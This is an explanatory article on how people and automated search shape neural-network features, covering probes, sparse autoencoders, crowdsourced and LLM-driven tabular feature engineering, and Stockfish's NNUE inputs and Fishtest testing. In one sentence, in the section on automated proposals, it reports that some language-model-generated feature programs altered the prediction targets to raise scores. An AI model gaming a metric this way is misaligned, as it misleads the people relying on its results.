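# Building Neural Network Representations with Human Input and Automated Search

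## What a representation is and where people can act on it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. A common rule is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. A *feature* is one measurable property within a representation. A *concept* is a property that people can name and recognise, such as "has a yellow beak". A feature may or may not match a concept.

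In most networks, an optimisation procedure finds the internal features during training, and researchers examine them afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on network internals, that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A person who wants a network to rely on one property, or to stop relying on another, therefore has no obvious place to specify this. Several lines of research try to provide such a place, from hand-written input features to edits of a trained network.

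### A bird classifier

A network that names the species of bird in a photograph is usually tested on CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with labels for 312 attributes such as bill shape. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found this collection in 72 of 123 papers on networks built around named concepts. A photograph enters the network as pixel values. The last layer before the output holds perhaps 768 numbers, written together as *h*, and the network computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of them.

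Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the network only has to decide whether a bird is a blue jay. For one photograph of a jay it outputs a probability of 0.3, where the right answer is 1. A loss function turns that error into a single number, and calculus gives the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

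new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose one unit in the last layer has the value 0.5 for this photograph, and a weight of 0.2 connects it to the "blue jay" score. Under the standard loss, the gradient for that weight is (0.3 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.35, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.235. The calculation also continues backwards through earlier layers, changing their weights so that the unit responds more strongly to this photograph next time.

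After many thousands of such steps, the unit may track blue plumage, because doing so helps lower the loss. It may also track bird feeders, if the jays in the training photographs often sit on them. The feeder feature is *spurious*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. The update rule does not refer to plumage or feeders, so it treats both alike.

### From hand-designed to learned features

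According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), until 2012 software computed image representations mostly with fixed procedures that researchers had designed. One of these, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides an image into blocks and measures how strongly edges run in each direction. Another, SIFT, describes small patches in a similar way. The software learned only the final step, a simple classifier that took these representations as input.

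The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, shows how abruptly this changed. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which a system's five best guesses are all wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports an error of 25.8% for the best 2011 entry. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million weights, trained directly on pixel colours, and reached 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used engineered image descriptors, reached 26.2%, close to the previous year's best. The vast majority of 2013 entries used deep networks, and by 2014 the best error was 6.7%.

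The lowest layers of the Toronto network learned filters that resembled traditional hand-made ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes higher layers as building on these to represent eyes, noses or blades of grass. But *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) pointed out that researchers knew little about what the new networks' layers encoded, whereas SIFT and HOG can be understood intuitively as counts of edges.

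In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew a general argument from episodes like this one. Computation keeps getting cheaper. Within one project, the amount available looks fixed, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it works. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it (search and learning) overtake the systems that contain human knowledge. Sutton traces this pattern through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding structure, not the structure they have found themselves.

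The ImageNet results support Sutton's argument about long-run accuracy. The argument is less useful for deciding what to do with a small dataset today, and Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. That help was large in one experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues. They generated 1,000 Sudoku boards and asked networks to judge which were valid, abstaining whenever they could not meet a 99% accuracy target. An ordinary network could decide 2.6% of the boards, while one that first checked each row, column and block as a separate concept could decide 79.8%. Sutton's essay also doesn't discuss control. For example, the owner of a bird classifier may want it to ignore feeders even when using them raises its test score.

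### Concepts as directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so a concept such as "blue feathers" is better approximated as a *direction* in activation space, the space of all values that the 768 numbers in *h* can take. If *h* had only two numbers and the direction for blue feathers were (0.6, 0.8), a photograph with *h* = (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A photograph with *h* = (3, −1) would score 1.0, even though its first number is larger. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, this weighted sum approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to *h* changes the network's behaviour accordingly. The whole representation is then roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength.

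There is reason to expect networks to represent concepts roughly as directions, because layers compute weighted sums and the next layer can easily use a property laid out along a direction. Formal results support this only for the last layer, though, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) warns against extending them to other layers. The survey also collects counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. The claim that many concepts are approximately directions can be defended, but not all concepts are.

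Directions also let a network store more features than it has numbers, an arrangement known as *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, adapted here to birds. A single number is +1 for blue feathers, −1 for webbed feet, and 0 for neither. The code fails only when a bird has both, because the two values cancel. If each property independently appears in 5% of photographs, that happens in one photograph out of 400. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesized explanation for the tangled units of large language models.

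A *probe* is the simplest tool for finding a direction. People label photographs for the concept, a researcher records *h* for each one, and a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, learns to predict the label from *h*. If it also predicts the labels of new photographs, *h* contains the information in a form that such a classifier can extract. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which concept the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

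A probe can fail to find a property that the network represents. In the feathers-and-feet code, no linear readout can account for more than half the variation in either property, but a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when both properties are rare. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use because its later layers ignore it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale and put probe results near the bottom. Claims near the top require someone to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour.

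A probe needs a concept that somebody has named in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* works in the opposite order: automated search finds candidate features, and people (or another model) name them afterwards. It is a second, smaller network trained on the recorded activity of the first, and it has two parts:

- The encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature values: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ).
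- The decoder rebuilds the original activity from that list: *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature.

Gradient descent trains both parts to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in *z*)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in *z*, which pushes most of its values to zero, so the decoder has to reconstruct each input from a few of the many features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise training could shrink every value in *z* and enlarge the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making *z* sparser.

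*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a vision model and a bird-classification task. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, 32 for every number in the layer it took as input. The researchers looked at the image patches that activated each feature most and identified one feature as "blue feathers". When they lowered its activation for a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird of the same family. This is a single illustrative picture, but it provides a kind of evidence that no probe supplies, because the researchers changed the feature and the prediction changed in a sensible way.

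Sparse autoencoders give an imperfect list of a network's concepts. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned one, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one covers the same case, so a "blue feathers" feature might not activate on jays. More awkwardly, Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

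### Where people can act

Probes and autoencoders are inspection tools as long as the classifier's computation stays the same. To help build the representation, people have to change something, and they can do so in five places.

| Place | What a person could change in the bird classifier | What inspection alone would be |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Supply measured beak length alongside the pixels | Check which pixels affect the prediction |
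| Training labels and concepts | Mark "yellow beak" on each photograph and train a unit to match | Look through the labels for patterns |
| Training update | Penalise reliance on feeders while the weights are still moving | Track when a feeder feature forms |
| Finished weights | Alter the weights that link feeders to jays | Locate those weights |
| Activity at run time | Turn down "blue feathers" for one photograph | Read off its value |

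People often inspect a representation first, because they need to find a direction or unit to act on. The places where people can act also overlap. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units match named concepts. A user can overwrite a wrong value for "yellow beak" in this layer at run time, but only because annotators labelled beaks before training.

Where a person changes a model affects how easily they can undo the change. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to change a trained language model. Retraining the weights usually improves the target task reliably, but it takes a lot of computation, is hard to reverse and is liable to disturb unrelated behaviour. Prompts alter the input, and steering adds a direction to the model's activity. Both leave the weights unchanged, so the user can undo their effect by no longer applying them.

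### Scale, and who does the correcting

A method that works on a dozen bird attributes may be useless for a large language model. Three quantities let us compare methods across such different settings: the number of features, the amount of data or size of the model, and the hours of human work. These quantities grow at very different rates. CUB-200 has 312 attributes, the vision autoencoder above has 24,576 features, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), judging by its title, deals with millions.

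Human labelling is hard to scale to large datasets or large numbers of features. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) paid 89 people to describe bird photographs and give a probability for each plausible answer. Each participant covered 28 groups of attributes for two photographs, for a total of 4,984 judgements. At that rate, labelling all of CUB-200 would take nearly 5,900 participants. Naming features after a model has learned them also takes a long time. If each feature took one minute, one person would need about eight working years to name a million.

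Researchers therefore often replace the person with a *simulated user*, which may be the correct labels from the dataset, a rule that errs at a fixed rate, or a language model. This is a reasonable way to find out how much ideal corrections would improve a model. If perfect answers barely help, real ones are unlikely to help much. A good result is harder to generalise to people, who make mistakes and have doubts. Collins and colleagues' participants tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. When the researchers gave these judgements to a trained model as corrections, some corrected its predictions and others made right predictions wrong. The sample leaned towards photographs that are difficult for models, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but researchers clearly cannot assume that people's corrections are always right.

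A simulated user can match a person's accuracy and still be a poor substitute, because it matters which concepts it gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert and a language model as stand-ins on a task about cartoon robots. Each was right on about 80% of concepts. Corrections from the simulated expert recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, while those from the language model recovered only 11%, because its mistakes clustered on the concept that most often needed correcting.

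Direct comparisons with people come mostly from other tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the customer in conversations with a retail assistant. On tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, its success rate with American participants was 39.0%. Some of this gap may be noise, since each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs. But changing the model that played the customer also changed overall success by up to nine percentage points. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) examined how much people rely on a model's answers, and also found that the language models it tested could not replace human measurements.

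Real users also react to the system they are correcting. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes people who taught a robot by answering its constant stream of questions. They grew annoyed, and some stopped paying attention. The paper also describes a professional cellist who, while training a neural network to recognise her gestures, learned from its output that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

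## People write features and software selects among them

A bird classifier that receives a measured beak length alongside the pixels doesn't have to learn to measure beaks from photographs. Researchers rarely write such inputs for images any more, but they still write them for *tabular data*, which is anything arranged in rows and columns, such as bank records, patient files or survey answers. Each column is a feature, and anyone who understands the data can compute new columns from the old ones. Usually a person or a program proposes a column, and software tests whether it improves the model's predictions.

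### Propose, refit, keep or discard

MIT News' *Crowdsourcing big-data analysis* gives a simple case. A sales database may contain revenues and date ranges, but it can take a person to see that the useful quantity is revenue divided by the length of the range. Suppose a model has to predict which temporary shops will return next year, and that it has four past shops to learn from:

| Shop | Revenue | Days open | Revenue per day | Returned? |
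|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 30 | $30 | No |
| B | $1,600 | 20 | $80 | Yes |
| C | $400 | 5 | $80 | Yes |
| D | $300 | 10 | $30 | No |

The simplest possible model is a rule with one threshold on one column. A rule based on either revenue or days gets at least one shop wrong, wherever the threshold is set. A threshold of $55 on the new column gets all four right. A more flexible model could approximate the ratio from the two original columns, but it would need more examples.

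Fitting four shops proves very little, so the software also checks the column on validation rows, which the model did not see in training. Say the model predicts 150 of 200 validation rows correctly without revenue per day. The software refits the model with the column, and the model gets 164 right, so the software keeps it. Someone then proposes revenue multiplied by days. Adding that column lowers the number right to 161, so the software discards it.

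Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, write the task as one optimisation inside another:

choose φ to minimise *L*(θ\*(φ), validation data), where θ\*(φ) minimises *L*(θ, training data)

Here φ is the set of added columns, θ the model's weights and *L* the loss. The inner problem is ordinary training. The outer problem takes a lot of computation because each candidate set of columns requires training a new model. Most programs therefore add one proposal at a time and keep it only if the validation loss falls.

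This shortcut can reject two columns that would help only as a pair. It can also accept useless columns, because on 200 rows a useless column can easily gain two or three correct answers by chance. After fifty proposals, the model may include several of them. Careful researchers hold back a third set of rows, the test set, and use it only for the final score.

Even a good column gives its author limited control over what the model learns. The column makes a property easy for the model to use, but training may still give it little weight, and the model can still use a spurious column elsewhere in the table. If the model is a neural network, its hidden layers also form their own features from the columns, as they do from the hand-designed inputs of a chess engine.

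### Pooling features from many people

Different people notice different things in a table, so a crowd might write better features than an individual. Smith, Wedge and Veeramachaneni (2017) hired 41 freelance data scientists for *FeatureHub*, and 32 of them submitted at least one feature. Each had five hours to learn a web platform and work on two problems, which left at most two and a half hours per problem. Both problems came from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. One was to predict the country in which a user of the rental site Airbnb would make a first booking, and the other was to predict the sale prices of Russian apartments, using data from the bank Sberbank.

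A contributor wrote a short Python function that turned the tables into one column of numbers. The platform fitted a model with that column and showed the contributor the score. At the end, auto-sklearn, a program that chooses and tunes models automatically, spent six hours building a single model from everyone's features.

The scores came within 0.03 of the winning entry on the Airbnb problem and 0.05 on the Sberbank problem, but most entries did better. The Airbnb model beat about a quarter of the entries, ranking 1,089th of 1,461, and the Sberbank model beat fewer than a fifth, ranking 2,067th of 2,536. The freelancers had only an afternoon, however, compared with weeks or months for the competitors. Smith and colleagues reasonably describe the result as "good-enough" for an organisation that wants a model within a day.

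The crowd's 1,952 features were also less varied than that number suggests, because one person contributed 1,444 of them by registering near-copies in a loop, apparently in the hope of a larger bonus. The other 31 people wrote about 500. Pooling still helped on the Sberbank problem, where the joint model beat the best model built from one person's features by 0.06, which was more than the gap between the joint model and the winner.

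*Enabling Collaborative Data Science Development with the Ballet Framework* (Smith, Cito and colleagues, 2020) describes Ballet, a later system from the same research group that organises feature writing like open-source software. A contributor submits one feature definition to a shared code repository. Fifteen automatic tests check that the code runs and produces usable values. A statistical test then estimates the *conditional mutual information* between the new feature and the target, meaning how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the target once the existing features are known. A near-copy of an existing feature scores close to zero, so submitting hundreds of them achieves nothing. If the score passes a threshold, a program can merge the feature without human review and remove older features that the new one makes redundant.

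In the main trial, 27 people wrote features that used raw US census responses to predict whether someone earned more than $84,770 a year. The project accepted 28 features from 22 of these contributors. For comparison, two outside data scientists each worked on the task alone for up to four hours, and Google's AutoML Tables, a commercial service that builds models automatically, did the whole task by itself.

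| Features from | Model built by | Accuracy on test rows | Rows on which the system failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet contributors | Google AutoML | 87.6% | 0% |
| Expert 2 | Expert 2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Ballet contributors | Expert 2 | 84.0% | 0% |
| Ballet contributors | Expert 1 | 82.8% | 0% |
| Expert 1 | Expert 1 | 81.4% | 0% |
| Google AutoML | Google AutoML | 46.2% | 47.5% |

Smith and colleagues take this as support for combining human features with automated modelling. The combination did beat both experts, but the comparison with full automation is harder to interpret because Google's service crashed on almost half the test rows. If those rows were counted as wrong answers, which the figures suggest, the service was right on about 88% of the rows it could process. If so, the human features made the system robust to messy data, but there is no sign that they made its predictions more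 accurate. Ballet's features also improved the first expert's model but worsened the second's.

The contributors' choices reflected what they knew. Of the backgrounds the study recorded, familiarity with survey data was most strongly related to good results. Five features used educational attainment, while the group left 72% of the 494 available variables unused. One unused variable was a person's relationship to the head of the household, which separates adult children from their parents and was useful to Google's service. One participant asked whether a feature had to mean something to a human or only score well, and the acceptance test measured only the statistics.

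### What expert features add

Both crowds worked quickly. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, studied features that people had spent longer developing. They reimplemented the features from one high-ranking solution to each of ten Kaggle contests and trained several modern models on them. They then submitted the predictions to Kaggle and recorded what share of the original entrants each model would have beaten.

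For every model tested, the expert features improved results more on average than choosing a different model or tuning its settings. In a fraud-detection contest, the best single model ranked ahead of 99% of entrants with the features, up from 66% without them. In a contest on predicting customer transactions, it rose from 52% to 96%. But in contests on employee access and product classification, the best model did slightly worse with the features unless the experts' code could also use the unlabelled test rows.

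These figures reflect exceptionally good human work, because the researchers selected solutions that had already succeeded. Some of that work is also moving into software. CatBoost, a program that builds its predictions from many decision trees, gained much less from the expert features than other models did. It already computes several of the category encodings that experts would otherwise write by hand. Still, in six of the ten contests, no model reached the top ranks without human effort.

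### Automating the proposals

Programs can also write candidate features. Deep Feature Synthesis, which Kanter and Veeramachaneni introduced in 2015, follows the links between tables. Given linked tables of customers and orders, it computes features such as each customer's number of orders, average order value and largest order, and it can apply further operations to the results. MIT News notes that this approach works less well when the data lack such structure. When researchers projected features from FeatureHub's data onto two dimensions, the human-written ones covered a wider area than those from Deep Feature Synthesis, though a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

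OpenFE (2023) applies a fixed list of operations to columns and filters the results. The number of candidates grows quickly. With 100 numeric columns and four arithmetic operations, there are almost 20,000 two-column candidates. Such a program will try revenue divided by postcode as well as revenue divided by days, because it has no information about what the columns mean.

Language models can use the column names. CAAFE, which Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced in 2023, gives a language model a description of the dataset and prompts it to write Python code that computes a new feature. CAAFE then tests the feature, returns the result to the language model and prompts it for another. According to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), CAAFE raised average ROC AUC across 14 datasets from 0.79 to 0.82. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case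 above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The same paper says that domain experts often find the resulting features hard to interpret.

Later systems add elaborate search procedures, but the improvements are mostly small. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.906 for its own method, 0.899 for CAAFE, 0.898 for Deep Feature Synthesis, 0.896 for OpenFE and 0.891 with no added features. Deep Feature Synthesis, a 2015 method that uses no language model, scored almost the same as CAAFE. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), which combines a language model with a search for mathematical formulas, also reports differences from CAAFE that are mostly under one point.

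Some of these gains may come from luck in selection. Hao and colleagues rebuilt 15 published methods as 24 configurations with shared code, using GPT-4o as the language model, and tested them on six random splits of the data. On the smaller classification datasets, the configuration with the highest validation gain improved accuracy by 3.55 percentage points on validation rows, but by only 0.73 points on test rows. When they gave the same features to AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many kinds of model, test accuracy fell by 0.32 points. The configuration closest to CAAFE showed the same pattern, gaining 2.04 points on validation rows and 0.45 on test rows, but losing 0.34 on test rows with AutoGluon. With AutoGluon, the largest average gain on these datasets was 0.31 points, from Autofeat, an older program without a language model. However, Autofeat did not improve results on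 the regression datasets.

On datasets with more than 100,000 rows, the gap between validation and test gains almost disappeared, as expected if small validation sets were the problem. The most striking result came from a table of a million poker hands, where the task is to name the type of hand. Features written as code raised the test accuracy of a random forest, a standard model made of many decision trees, by about 26 points, from 74% to almost 100%. AutoGluon gained nothing from most of the same features, presumably because its stronger models had already learned the rules from the raw cards. Written features seem to help most when the model could not easily have found the pattern itself.

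The selection step matters at least as much as the proposals. When Hao and colleagues removed the component that filters features, validation gains fell by about 40%. Some generated programs altered the values the model was supposed to predict, which raised the score without improving anything. Hao and colleagues left human-written descriptions and human participants out of their main comparison, arguing that these don't scale and make methods harder to compare.

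### Asking a person only when it pays

If features are easy to propose but take a lot of time or computation to test, a person may be most useful in choosing what to test next. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. In CAAFE, the language model both proposes a feature and implicitly selects it for testing. In Li and colleagues' system, the language model proposes features, but a separate statistical model selects which to test and can trigger a request for a person's opinion.

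In each round, the language model proposes 15 operations, which join the untested ones from earlier rounds. The system turns each operation into a list of numbers with two parts. One part is a text embedding, which places operations with similar descriptions close together, and the other records which columns the operation uses.

A Bayesian neural network then predicts each operation's utility, meaning its effect on the validation score. An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights, so it gives a range of predictions for the same operation. The average of these, μ, is the expected utility. Their standard deviation, σ, measures uncertainty, which is large for operations unlike anything tested so far. The system computes an upper and a lower confidence bound:

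UCB = μ + √β × σ

LCB = μ − √β × σ

with β = 2 ln(*N*π²*t*² / 3δ), where *N* is the number of candidates, *t* is the round and δ is the accepted probability of error, set at 0.1. In the first round, with 15 candidates, √β is about 3.5. Without a person, the system tests the operation with the highest UCB. This favours operations that look good and also operations about which little is known, so the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of feature.

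When a person is available, the system takes the operation with the highest UCB, A, and the one with the second highest, B. It asks which is more promising only if two conditions hold:

- The intervals overlap: UCB of B > LCB of A. Otherwise B is almost certainly worse and an answer could not help.
- The uncertainty is worth the trouble: √β × (σ of A + σ of B) ≥ γ, where γ is the cost of asking. Li and colleagues set γ to 4 by experiment.

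Suppose A has an expected utility of 1.0 with σ = 0.8, and B has 0.6 with σ = 0.7. With √β = 3.5, the interval for A runs from −1.8 to 3.8 and the interval for B from −1.85 to 3.05. The intervals overlap, and the second quantity is 3.5 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 5.25, so the system requests human input. If further tests reduce the σ values to 0.3 and 0.2, the second quantity falls to 1.75 and the system chooses by itself.

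The second condition relies on an upper limit for the gain from switching from A to B, which is the UCB of B minus the LCB of A. Li and colleagues state that this difference never exceeds √β times the sum of the two uncertainties, but that is true only when B's expected utility is no higher than A's. The confidence bounds also depend on the network estimating its own uncertainty correctly, which is a strong assumption after only a few tests.

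The system treats the person's answer as evidence that may be wrong. If a setting of the weights predicts that A is better by 1, the system assumes an 84% probability that a person would choose A. If it predicts no difference, the probability is 50%. The answer shifts the distribution towards weights that agree with it. The system then recomputes both UCBs and tests the column with the higher one. It keeps that column only if the validation score improves, whatever the person preferred.

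### Results with a simulated expert and with real people

Li and colleagues compared their system with OpenFE, AutoGluon, CAAFE and OCTree, which uses a decision tree to give feedback to a language model. The main experiment covered 13 classification datasets and two kinds of prediction model, a small neural network (MLP) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured how much of the best competitor's error their system removed. If the best competitor reaches an AUC of 90% and their system reaches 91%, the reduction is 10%.

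| Prediction model | Average error reduction without feedback | With simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.24% | 8.96% |
| XGBoost | 9.02% | 11.23% |

The last figure may be slightly too low. The paper's scores for the individual datasets give about 12.2%, which also fits its statement that feedback added 3.21 percentage points. Much of the average comes from one dataset on airline passenger satisfaction. Without it, the MLP figures fall to about 4.5% and 5.7%.

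GPT-4o both proposed the features and simulated the expert in this experiment, so no person took part. To make its feedback more like an expert's, the researchers gave it a list of the most important columns, calculated with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each column contributes to a model's predictions. The improvement in the last column may therefore come from the SHAP information, which a program could use directly. With XGBoost, however, simulated feedback lowered the score on the diabetes and heart-disease datasets.

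The reported gains may also be inflated, because the system keeps features that raise the validation score and the paper describes only training and validation rows, with no separate test set. Hao and colleagues found that gains measured this way can shrink by more than three quarters on new rows. The competing language-model methods had the same advantage, but a more effective search may also fit chance patterns in the validation rows more closely.

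Studies with real people are small. *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (2024) gave 14 practitioners a prototype that showed feature suggestions from both people and AI, and studied their perceptions and experience. Li and colleagues did measure performance, with 31 machine learning engineers, researchers and graduate students. Everyone worked on the airline dataset, where the simulated gains had been largest, and received SHAP explanations at the start. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three arms:

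- The participant led, telling the language model in words which feature to create in each round.
- The system chose the features, and the language model decided when to ask the participant for a comparison.
- The system chose the features and asked only when the two conditions above held.

Participants in the third arm ended with significantly better models than those who led the process themselves (p = 0.011). They finished faster than participants in either of the other arms and reported less mental effort. The paper reports no significant difference in model performance between the second and third arms, so the rule for when to ask saved time and effort but did not clearly produce better features.

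The study supports asking people for occasional comparisons over having them direct every step, at least for technically trained users on this dataset. Because all three arms included a person, it provides no evidence that the people's answers improved on what the software would have selected alone.

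## How Stockfish combines human-proposed inputs with learned weights

Stockfish is a free chess program that is stronger than any human player. Its developers propose input features for a small neural network, and training sets the network's weights. Volunteers then lend their computers to play test games, which show whether a proposal makes the program stronger, and the developers publish the results. They have worked on the network's inputs since 2020, whereas the freelancers who wrote features for FeatureHub had five hours.

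### From a handcrafted evaluation to a network

To choose a move, Stockfish searches through a very large number of continuations. It can't follow most of them to the end of the game, so it needs an *evaluation*, a function that scores how good a position is. Until 2020 this function was handcrafted. Experts wrote formulas for chess concepts, and developers tuned the numbers in them through test games. For example, a formula might add a bonus for a rook on a file without pawns and subtract a penalty for two pawns on the same file.

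In August 2020 the developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" whose design came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs describe little more than where the pieces stand, and it was trained on millions of positions scored by a search. The Stockfish team compared the new evaluation with the old one over 60,000 games, giving each side ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The engine with the network took 63% of the points, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength.

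The developers kept the old handcrafted evaluation, roughly a quarter of the program, for three more years, partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces the developers' note on its removal in 2023, says that this "did not materialize". Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation puts the handcrafted evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network. Removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo. By then the engine used it only in positions where one side was already far ahead, because it was faster there and its errors rarely mattered.

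### Inputs that a move barely changes

Each input feature of the 2020 network combines a king's square with the type, colour and square of one other piece, for example "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The feature is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. There are 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 combinations. One spare slot for each king square brings the total to the 41,024 inputs per side described in the archived wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*. At most 30 of them can be 1 at once, since a chess game starts with 32 pieces and two are kings.

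The first layer has 256 units for each side. It therefore needs 41,024 × 256 weights, or about 10.5 million, while all the later layers together have about 17,000. Computing such a large layer from scratch for every position would take too long. But because every input is 0 or 1, each unit's value is just the sum of the weights for the features that are currently true, plus a constant. The engine stores these sums in what programmers call an *accumulator*. When a pawn moves from e2 to e4, each unit needs only two operations:

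new sum = old sum − weight for the pawn on e2 + weight for the pawn on e4

With 30 pieces on the board besides the kings, a full calculation takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions per side. Updating the existing sums takes 512 additions and subtractions. Chess for All Ages (2020), a chess blog, explains that updating works only for the first layer, because a move changes the values in later layers too much. The later layers are so small that calculating them in full adds little work. A king move changes every feature that contains that king's square, so the engine has to recompute that side's sums in full.

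People chose to pair pieces with the king for two reasons. The pairing gives the network useful chess information, since a pawn on g2 is worth more when it shelters a king on g1. It also saves arithmetic, because kings move less often than other pieces, at least while the board is full. In *NNUE incomplete?*, a discussion among chess programmers, Redding says that good candidates for such inputs are meaningful but rarely change. In 2021 the developers also began to treat left-right mirror images as equivalent, which halved the size of the input layer (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, 2021).

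### Adding threats to the inputs

In November 2025 the developers added a second family of features, the *threat inputs*. In the note for this change, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, the contributor sscg13 (2025) defined a threat input as a pair of pieces on particular squares, active when the first piece attacks the square of the second. For example, a white bishop on b5 and a black knight on c6 form such a pair. A bishop that defends a knight of its own colour also counts.

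The older inputs already contain the positions of both pieces, so in principle the network could detect the attack. But the first layer makes this difficult because it adds separate contributions for the bishop and the knight, and neither depends on where the other piece is. Only the later layers can respond to the combination, and they are small. For a rook or a queen, they would also need to account for any piece in between. A threat input represents the attack directly.

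The developers specify which pairs to list, and training sets the weights. With the handcrafted evaluation, developers had to specify how much a threat was worth. The new design still took a lot of human work: more than half a year, over 11,000 messages in the main discussion, and earlier versions in three other engines.

### How Fishtest accepts or rejects a change

Fishtest distributes test games to volunteers' computers. It plays the modified engine against the current one in pairs of games, swapping colours for the second game so that neither version gains from a lopsided opening. It doesn't play a fixed number of games. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains that a fixed sample wastes observations when the answer is clear early, and that when the difference is tiny, no sample size chosen in advance is sure to be large enough.

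The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses about the change. For a test of whether a simplification does harm, Fishtest uses these:

- H₀: the change makes the engine weaker by 1.75 points.
- H₁: the change makes the engine stronger by 0.25 points.

The points are *normalised Elo*, which divides the difference in strength by how much results vary from game to game. As results come in, the software calculates how probable they are under each hypothesis. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which rises when results favour H₁ and falls when they favour H₀.

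The error rates determine when the test stops. Suppose the developers want to accept a change 95% of the time if H₁ is true and only 5% of the time if H₀ is true. Acceptance must then be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. A test achieves this, apart from a small overshoot in the last games, if it accepts the change once the results are 19 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944. For rejection, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, whose logarithm is −2.944. Fishtest therefore continues until the LLR reaches about 2.94 or −2.94.

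In February 2026, sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, proposed removing the threat inputs in which the attacked or defended piece is a king. The new version of the network, SFNNv11, was 13 megabytes smaller and needed about 0.8 fewer threat updates each time the engine updated its accumulator. The short test ended after 33,664 games, or 16,832 pairs:

| Points for the new version, out of 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
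|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 136 | 3,926 | 8,501 | 4,112 | 157 |

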